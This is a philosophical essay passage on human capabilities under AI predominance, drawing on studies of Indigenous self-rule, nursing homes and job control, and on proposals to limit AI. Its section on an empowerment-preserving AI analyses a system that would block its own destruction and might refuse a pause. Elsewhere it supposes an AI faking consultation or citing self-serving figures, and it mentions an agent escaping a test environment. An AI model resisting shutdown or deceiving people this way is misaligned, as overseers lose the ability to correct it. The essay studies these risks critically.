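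In 1975 the US Congress let tribes take over programmes that the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs had run for them. Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt of the Harvard Project on American Indian Economic Development compared reservations that had prospered with those that hadn't, and report finding no case of sustained economic development in which outsiders made the major decisions. In a study of 75 tribes with substantial forests, productivity and timber prices rose with each forestry job that moved from the bureau to the tribe. Jonathan Taylor and Kalt's *American Indians on Reservations* (2005) found that real income per head rose by 36% during the 1990s on reservations with casinos and by 21% on those without, compared with 11% for the United States as a whole. Income per head on the reservations was still less than half the national average.

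The tribes that took control were not chosen at random and may already have been better organised. Cornell and Kalt also think that sovereignty works only with capable institutions that match a people's own idea of legitimate authority. Christian Dippel's *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014) supports this view. Incomes were about 30% lower on reservations where the US government had forced together bands with no history of shared rule than on other reservations.

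Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker's *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations* (2008) is less favourable to self-rule. Between 1969 and 1999, income per head grew by about 30 percentage points more on reservations where state courts had jurisdiction than on those with their own courts. Anderson and Parker think this happened because outsiders were more willing to lend and invest when a court they trusted could enforce the contract. AI firms might be similarly reluctant to trade with a human territory unless it gave up some control over its courts.

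Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998) covered nearly 200 communities in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. Young people in these communities killed themselves several times as often as other young people in the province, but more than half of the communities had no youth suicides at all. Chandler and Lalonde looked for six markers of what they called cultural continuity: self-government, efforts to secure title to traditional land, facilities for cultural activities, and some local control of schools, of health services, and of police and fire services. The yearly rate was about 138 suicides per 100,000 young people in communities with none of these markers and zero in communities with all six. Of the six, self-government was most strongly associated with a lower rate, which was 18 in communities that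 had it and 121 in those that didn't.

Chandler and Lalonde found much the same pattern in their follow-up for 1993 to 2000. With Darcy Hallett, they reported in *Aboriginal Language Knowledge and Youth Suicide* (2007) that the youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 in communities where at least half the people could hold a conversation in their own language, and about 97 per 100,000 in other communities.

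These rates are less reliable than they look because the communities are small. In a community with 100 young people, one death in five years raises the yearly rate from zero to 200 per 100,000. It is also uncertain which way the cause runs, since a community with fewer troubles may find it easier to win control of its schools. Mohan Kumar and Michael Tjepkema's *Suicide among First Nations People, Métis and Inuit* (2019), a Statistics Canada study of 2011 to 2016, found that differences in income, employment, education, marital status and place of residence statistically accounted for about 78% of First Nations people's extra risk. This finding is more about the gap between First Nations people and other Canadians than about gaps between First Nations communities, but it makes it harder to credit self-government alone for the lower rates. Greenland is another reason not to expect too much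 of self-government. It has had home rule since 1979, and its suicide rate has remained among the highest in the world.

The comparison is limited in other ways. Colonial governments had taken away Indigenous peoples' land, languages and often their children, so self-government may have helped partly by repairing those injuries. People who had grown up comfortably under AI might gain less from self-government. The outside power was also human, so tribal lawyers could learn its law as well as anyone, and voters elsewhere could be ashamed of what their government had done.

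Tribal self-government in the United States also depends partly on favour, because American courts accept that Congress has sweeping power over tribes. In the 1950s Congress decided to end its special relationship with many of them. The Menominee of Wisconsin, who had a profitable forest and sawmill, lost federal recognition in 1961. Their hospital closed, and their reservation became one of the poorest counties in the state. Congress could take away their self-rule, but they could still campaign to get it back. They did so for years, and Congress restored their status in 1973.

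### AI designed to preserve human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose making human power an AI system's objective, whereas guardians and treaties both try to restrain AI from outside. They start from Sen's idea of capability and measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could reach, including goals they don't have now.

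For each possible goal, let C be the probability that the person would reach it by trying, reduced slightly for delay. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham favour, the person's power in bits is

individual power = log₂(sum of C² over all possible goals).

Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each outcome had only a 50% chance of success, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives zero bits. Because C is squared, a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones.

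The AI then combines everyone's power in a way that favours the weakest:

combined power = −log₂(sum over all people of 2^(−ξ × individual power)),

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Take ξ = 1 and two people. If each has 2 bits, the result is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the result is about −0.09, although the two still have 4 bits between them. With ξ = 10, no gain to 1,023 other people who had one bit each could make up for taking one person's last bit. The full objective also looks ahead, and prefers steady and predictable power to power that comes and goes.

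Some useful behaviour follows without anyone programming it. Suppose a person wants either A or B, but gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay causes a 1% loss. If the AI obeys at once, the person's C is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the answers don't match, C rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers C slightly because of the delay, so the AI asks once and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham also show that such a system would avoid overwhelming people with options, and would make binding commitments about its behaviour, since people plan better when they know what it will do.

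The objective does well on Pettit's first condition. It counts goals nobody has thought of yet, so people couldn't raise their score by learning to want only what the AI was ready to give. It could restore a good deal of practical reason and bodily integrity, and would give the AI a reason to teach people.

It fits the rest of Nussbaum's list less well, because it counts all goals alike. Doubling the number of things the old man can do in his garden adds one bit, and so does letting him decide whether there is a dam. A gain in hobbies could therefore offset a loss of political control, but Nussbaum rules out trading one capability for another. Heitzig and Potham avoid a list of fundamental capabilities partly because one is hard to compile.

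The formula also undervalues voting. Suppose 301 villagers vote on the dam and the AI treats each of the old man's 300 neighbours as equally likely to vote either way. Whichever result he wants, he gets it about 52% of the time. Counting only those two results, his power is log₂(0.52² + 0.52²), or about −0.9 bits. If the AI simply builds the dam, one result is certain and the other impossible, so his power is log₂(1 + 0) = 0. By this measure, every villager has more power without the vote. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that measuring the power of groups as well might fix this. The village as a whole can secure either result, which is worth one bit.

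Heitzig and Potham acknowledge other gaps. The AI might gain more power than it gave to people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if doing so helped them coordinate. Somebody would have to decide who counts as human. Their results so far come from small mathematical models, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

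The most serious problem for a preserved humanity is the off switch. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI usually lets people pause it but stops them from destroying it, because its destruction would permanently reduce what they can do. It may refuse even a pause if people rely on it too much, and humans who got their food, medicine and law from AI would rely on it heavily. They would live under a rule that protected their power but that they couldn't repeal. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against human power, so that it has a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

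If the objective were built in reliably, human power would depend on whether the engineers had got the formula right, rather than on what the AI happened to want at the time. People who found a mistake later might have to persuade the AI to let them correct it.

### Limiting AI before it predominates

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also made human empowerment the goal, but proposed to protect it by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human empowerment as a reason both for this limit and for continuing to build AI. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it was vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

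Altman and Brockman propose two principles. The limits should loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable, and a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a considerable change from *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping it would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

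They suggest perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model does about as well as someone picking the next word from ten equally likely candidates. Researchers often use pretraining loss instead, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.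 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never used the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that monitoring and AI's share of the research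 deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores.

Larsen and colleagues add that better training methods would pile up unused under a limit, so a company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. They still think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, but that pause doesn't bind anyone else.

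An effective limit on AI's strength could protect more of the central capabilities than any other arrangement. People would still be needed at work and would still have problems that only they could solve, and states would still need their citizens. But medicine would advance more slowly, and some people would die of diseases that a stronger AI could have cured.

The proposal would limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, but it might not prevent AI predominance. Systems that were only slightly smarter could still outperform humans at nearly all tasks if they were cheap, fast and very numerous. A small gap would at least help people understand what the systems were doing, which Rost thinks is necessary for contesting their decisions. People would also need laws about what AI may decide if they wanted to keep making the decisions themselves.

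As long as companies set their own limits, everyone else depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give independent evaluators from several organisations much the same access as its own risk teams. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), would require embedded evaluators and a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement. States could go further, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Companies would then have to answer to courts, as the social security office does.

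### Who would enforce it

Courts can do this because companies are weaker than states, but a guardian's objection, a territory's boundary or a promise built into an AI would have to hold against systems stronger than any human institution.

Constitutional government gives some reason to hope that such arrangements could work. Many governments obey their judges, even though they control the army and the police and could ignore the rulings. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings that incriminated him. Nixon was commander-in-chief, and the court commanded little more than the guards at its own building. He handed over the tapes and resigned within about two weeks.

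Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) explains such cases as a coordination problem. A ruler needs the support of many people, and can usually get away with wronging some of them if the rest don't react. A constitution helps people agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, so they can all withdraw support at once. Nixon would have needed officials to obey him and senators to acquit him, and he had good reason to think they wouldn't.

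The Cherokees had the law on their side too. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia had no authority in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokees to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands of them died. Their case differed from Nixon's mainly in who objected. Many white Americans protested, but the politicians who wanted the land could govern without the protesters' support and didn't need the Cherokees at all.

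Under AI predominance, humans would be closer to the Cherokees' position, because the AI systems wouldn't need human cooperation. If several AI systems needed one another, they might enforce a constitution among themselves, much as Weingast describes. It would protect humans only if the systems treated a wrong to humans as a reason to withdraw support from the system that committed it. Human law could establish that rule at the start, but the AI systems would have to maintain it.

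In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so inferior in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought compassion would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own property only with our permission. This fairly describes the old man's position if nothing binds the AI.

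In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum rejects Hume's account, citing the growing inclusion of disabled people as evidence that people pursue justice for its own sake, even towards those who couldn't have forced them to. This is evidence that the strong sometimes accept limits on how they treat the weak. But disabled people also organised, sued and voted, and anyone may become disabled or have a disabled child. An AI would have no such personal reason to care, so its sense of justice would have to come from how people built it.

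A limit on AI therefore has one practical advantage over the other arrangements, in that people would first have to enforce it against other people. An AI company still needs engineers, electricity, customers and a bank, and a court can restrict its access to all of them. A law reserving a river for the people who live beside it would have the same advantage if they passed it while the builders of the dam still needed a permit.

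## Whether meeting part of the list is enough

Suppose people don't pass such laws in time. The old man still gets his heart valve, his Greek lessons and his evenings with the neighbour, but AI systems that answer to nobody decide about the river, the boundary and the tax on his house. He has several of the ten capabilities almost in full and lacks at least half of one. How bad this is depends partly on whether this lack damages his other capabilities. Even if it doesn't, we need a way to judge a life that is excellent in most respects and falls permanently short in one.

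### Being looked after like an infant

Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special role. She says they organise the other eight capabilities, meaning that each of the others must include them to be worthy of human dignity. If people eat well but have no say in planning their own health and diet, others are looking after them "the way we take care of infants". She also thinks health care is inadequate if it ignores people's need for privacy, and that offering people jobs isn't enough if nobody considers relationships in the workplace.

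This is a claim about what the other capabilities contain, so it doesn't imply that a person without choices will fall ill. Someone on a perfect diet that a machine chose may be extremely healthy.

Political control, which people under AI would most clearly lose, isn't one of the two organising capabilities. Many people today plan their meals, studies and marriages under governments they can't influence. But Nussbaum also says that affiliation organises the other capabilities because people deliberate about public policy together. If AI systems alone decide what clinics treat and what schools teach, health and education lack this shared deliberation, even though each patient chooses a treatment. The comparison with childhood still partly fits, because a good parent may let a six-year-old choose between two jumpers without letting the child decide how much the family spends on clothes.

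### Losses that cause other losses

Wolff and de-Shalit call a disadvantage corrosive if it causes others. Nussbaum applies the idea to Vasanti, a poor woman in the Indian state of Gujarat whose husband beat her. The violence also put her health, her friendships and her ability to plan at risk. Her brothers later lent her money, but they could demand it back or turn her out of the house at any time. A loan from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, gave her security as long as she kept up the payments. It also opened the way to work, politics, friendship and more self-respect. Wolff and de-Shalit call something with such widespread good effects a fertile functioning.

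People without political power have often suffered for it. Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, because rulers who face reporters and elections have a strong reason to get food to people. A reliable AI provider wouldn't need that pressure. Studies of people who are well provided for but have little control, including many in nursing homes and government offices, can help show whether powerlessness does harm even when supplies are secure.

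### A plant and a film night

In the 1970s the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents decline partly because they have almost nothing to decide. They tested this at a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and reported the results in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). The administrator told residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered each a plant to look after, and let them choose which night to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, nurses watered the plants, and the staff chose the film night.

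Three weeks later, residents on the fourth floor had improved more than those on the second in alertness, activity and general well-being. *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, in the World Database of Happiness, reports that staff ratings of happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratings covered only 45 residents, about half of those in the study.

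The follow-up made the experiment famous. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 fourth-floor residents had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor. Langer and Rodin then found an error in their calculation and published a correction. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% limit for significance. Green (2014), a psychologist, ran a more common test on the same deaths and also found no significant difference. According to McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, scholarly works had by then cited the study 848 times and the correction only six.

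Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants* that Langer and Rodin randomly assigned floors, not individual people, so a kinder nurse or a sunnier corridor could account for the results. Hall also concludes that there was no true effect on mortality. That goes too far, because 91 people are too few to show whether the fall in deaths from 30% to 15% was real, and if it was, the effect was very large.

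Another experiment from the same period is at least as relevant to life under a steady provider. Richard Schulz's *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976) describes a study in which students visited residents of a retirement home. One group of residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted, a second knew the times in advance, a third got visits at random, and a fourth got none. The residents who chose the times did better than those with random visits or none, but no better than those who knew the times in advance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from predictability, which an AI could offer without giving up any control.

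Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later reported in *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978) that the benefits hadn't lasted. After the visits ended, the residents who had been able to choose or predict them declined, while the others stayed about the same. There were only 40 residents, so this is weak evidence too, but it suggests that giving people control and then withdrawing it might leave them worse off than never giving it.

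Later research on nursing homes mostly points the same way but proves little about causes. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* followed Langer and Rodin's approach, but with only 14 residents in each group. Bradshaw, Anderson and Banday (2023) pooled the available studies and found a moderate correlation of 0.33 between residents' autonomy and their wellness, and a small one of −0.16 between external control and wellness. Fitter residents can also do more for themselves, which would produce a correlation even if autonomy had no effect on health. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* reports fewer adverse health events after a nursing home became more homelike and gave residents more say over their day. The building's layout also changed, so the effect of the extra say is hard to isolate.

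*Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a research review, found that residents wanted to decide about food, sleep, clothes, visitors, money and the decoration of their rooms. They saw this autonomy as a sign of respect and of their value as human beings, which is a reason to take small choices seriously. This fits Nussbaum's pairing of practical reason with affiliation, since a resident who isn't allowed to choose when to get up may also conclude that the staff don't respect him.

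### Civil servants' hearts

British civil servants have steady pay, pensions and free health care, yet those in junior grades have little control over their work. In *Contribution of Job Control and Other Risk Factors to Social Variations in Coronary Heart Disease Incidence* (1997), Michael Marmot, Hans Bosma and colleagues followed more than 7,000 of them in London for about five years. The odds of newly reported heart disease were about 50% higher in the lowest grade than in the highest. Low control at work explained more of this gap than any other factor the researchers examined, including standard risks such as smoking.

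Gloomy people might report both low control and chest pain, which would create a false link between the two. *Low Job Control and Risk of Coronary Heart Disease in Whitehall II* (1997), by Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, partly addressed this problem by showing that personnel managers' ratings of how much control each job gave also predicted heart disease. But the effect may be modest. *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (2012), by Mika Kivimäki, Solja Nyberg and colleagues, combined 13 European studies with nearly 200,000 participants and found a 23% higher risk of heart disease among people whose jobs combined heavy demands with little control. If the harm comes from that combination, a person with no boss and no deadlines might escape most of it.

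Outside work, too, people who feel in control tend to live longer. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* followed a national sample for 12 years and found lower mortality at each higher level of sense of control. When people's sense of control changed, so did their risk of death. The paper calls this link causal, but an undiagnosed illness could reduce both a person's sense of control and their life expectancy. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* followed older people for 11 years and also linked a higher sense of control to lower mortality. It found no sign that a low sense of control was more harmful to people of lower social status.

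These two studies measured a feeling of control, which an AI might be able to produce without giving people any real control. It could ask the old man's opinion about the dam, thank him, and then build what it had already planned. His heart might benefit as much as if he had influenced the decision.

The nursing-home and workplace studies also concern control over daily life. If the plants and the film night in Hamden did help, they helped residents who still had no say in how the home was run. The evidence therefore gives an AI government good reason to let people arrange their own days, but it doesn't show that people who can do this suffer physically when they have no power over public decisions. Studies of the unemployed and of Indigenous communities find worse harms, though many of those people had also suffered poverty or dispossession.

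Political powerlessness could still be corrosive, as Sen's observation about famine suggests. Suppose a cheap change to the water supply slowly damages people's hearing, and the AI's measure of health leaves hearing out. Voters could remove a human government that ignored them, but people under an AI that answers to nobody could only complain and hope it took an interest. As long as the AI paid attention to everything that mattered, they would lose only political control. If it stopped, they might lose other capabilities too, with no way to get them back.

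### The best outcome can still wrong someone

If losing power doesn't lead people to lose other capabilities, preserved humanity might be the best outcome available. Most people would choose comfort without power if the only alternative were extinction or a war that would kill half of everyone alive, and they would probably be right. This could still be what Nussbaum calls a tragic choice, in which even the best option involves a wrong.

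Nussbaum's example comes from Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*. Eteocles chooses to kill his brother, who is attacking their city. Nussbaum calls this a horrible wrong, but says the alternative, the destruction of Thebes, was clearly worse. She disagrees with Sen, who says we can't rank the options in tragic cases. She thinks some tragic choices have a best answer, even though choosing it still involves doing wrong.

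An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would weigh the large loss of political control against an even larger benefit and consider the matter settled. Nussbaum thinks that violating a basic entitlement does a harm nobody should have to bear in a fully just society, so it still requires a response even when the benefits are greater. If a city has to flood a village to save a million people downstream, it should still apologise to the villagers, rehouse them and look for a way never to do it again.

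But it isn't always clear who has done the wrong. If an AI could share power and refuses, the old man has a complaint against the AI. If people built it recklessly, he has a complaint against people who may be long dead. If nobody could have prevented the outcome, it begins to look more like a misfortune, like an earthquake, than a wrong.

A permanent loss of political control raises a further difficulty, because nobody could change the conditions behind it. Nussbaum thinks people can usually change the conditions that force a tragic choice, as Kerala did with its school meals, if the list is wise and the thresholds are reasonable. So either this is one of the rare cases where they can't, or the threshold is too high, or something is wrong with the list.

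### Keeping the threshold

Someone who treats this as a case without a way out can apply Nussbaum's rule as it stands. No amount of health or leisure makes up for a missing political capability, so a preserved humanity without one lives below the threshold. The best reason to keep this verdict is that it allows comfortable people to have a complaint. Nussbaum recalls Martin Luther King's comparison of an unkept promise to a cheque that comes back marked "insufficient funds". The holder is still owed the money, however comfortable their life is. If the standard allowed trade-offs, people who were comfortable enough would no longer have a claim to the missing capability.

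On Nussbaum's account, the people this verdict describes keep their full dignity even though their conditions fail to match it, so the verdict is not an insult to them.

The main weakness of requiring the whole list is that it doesn't distinguish between very different failures. It groups the old man with a starving labourer in 1770 and nearly everyone else who has ever lived. An AI designer might conclude that, since any future that falls short of the full list fails, the details don't matter. Nussbaum can answer that failures differ, and that we should bring people closer to a threshold even when we can't get them over it. A state that can't yet afford secondary schools for everyone should at least equalise access to primary schools. By the same reasoning, an AI that gave a village the final word on its orchard would be doing better than one that gave it nothing. But the comparison is imperfect,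 because a country that builds primary schools can hope to build secondary schools later, while a village under permanent AI rule might never gain control of anything more than its orchard.

### Lowering the threshold

Nussbaum's own advice that a threshold should be "aspirational but not utopian" supports a different response. She warns against setting it so high that no nation could meet it under current conditions, because tragic conflicts would then be everywhere, and no ingenuity could resolve them. If humans can't have an effective say in a world of superintelligences without disaster, a threshold that requires it looks utopian.

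Better medicine would plausibly raise the threshold for life. If a threshold can rise when more becomes possible, it seems arbitrary to say it can't fall when less is possible.

Some things are impossible because people in power prevent them. In 1850 a Virginia planter could truthfully have said that the people he enslaved had no realistic prospect of voting, but they had none because of men like him. Nussbaum notes that for centuries people didn't recognise a wife's right to refuse her husband sex as a crucial part of bodily integrity. A threshold adjusted to what husbands then allowed would have left that right out. The purpose of a threshold is to show when those in power aren't doing enough, and they would always meet one that was lowered to whatever they permit.

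One could lower the threshold only for what nobody can provide. Perhaps no human will ever be able to follow a plan with a billion interacting parts, so it would be unreasonable to count everyone as deprived because they can't. An AI could, however, answer a complaint or allow a binding vote on the reservoir, and might simply refuse. But the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the AI says that binding votes would cause two million avoidable deaths a year. This may be true, in which case political control would do terrible harm. The people deciding whether to lower the threshold couldn't check the figure, and the AI would be reporting on the harm from limiting its own power.

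It also matters when someone makes the argument. People born under AI predominance might reasonably adjust their hopes to a world they didn't choose. A company that made the same argument today would be citing an impossibility it was helping to bring about.

### Revising the list

Perhaps Nussbaum's list suits only some kinds of society. Elections, property rights and equal access to jobs make sense among people who are roughly equal in power and ability. For most of history humans lived by hunting and gathering, without employers or elections, and it would be strange to say that all those lives fell short of human dignity. Nussbaum thinks that what an animal is owed depends on its species and form of life. If AI changed the human form of life as deeply as farming did, humans might need a different list too, and she accepts that the list can change.

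However, Nussbaum says that an item removed from the list would go back to the ordinary political process. If the item is political participation, and AI systems make all the decisions, there is no such process for it to go back to. She also did not write the list only for equals, since it covers people with severe cognitive disabilities, and a large gap in power seems to make guarantees more necessary.

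Ratti and Graves recall an earlier and harsher remark of Nussbaum's, that a society which overrides these liberties gives its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction". They also observe that technology can change what people take a capability to be, as social media have changed how people think about personal relationships. After a few generations under AI, people might understand political participation as filling in a satisfaction survey, and so revise the list without ever discussing it. Nussbaum's safeguard is to judge an argument by its quality rather than by how many people support it. This protects the list against a contented majority, but much less against an AI that can produce an excellent argument for anything.

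A more promising revision would reword the political item instead of deleting it. Hunter-gatherers had no parliaments, but in many bands people could change the decision about where to camp next by arguing. The item could drop voting and require instead that people be able to challenge the decisions that govern their lives, and that whoever hears the challenge has to answer it and may have to give way. This wording would suit a world with or without elections. But it would do little to help preserved humanity pass, because rule by an AI that answered to nobody would fail the new requirement as clearly as the old one. Hunter-gatherers who lost the argument could also often leave and join another band, which people under a single AI government might not be able to do.
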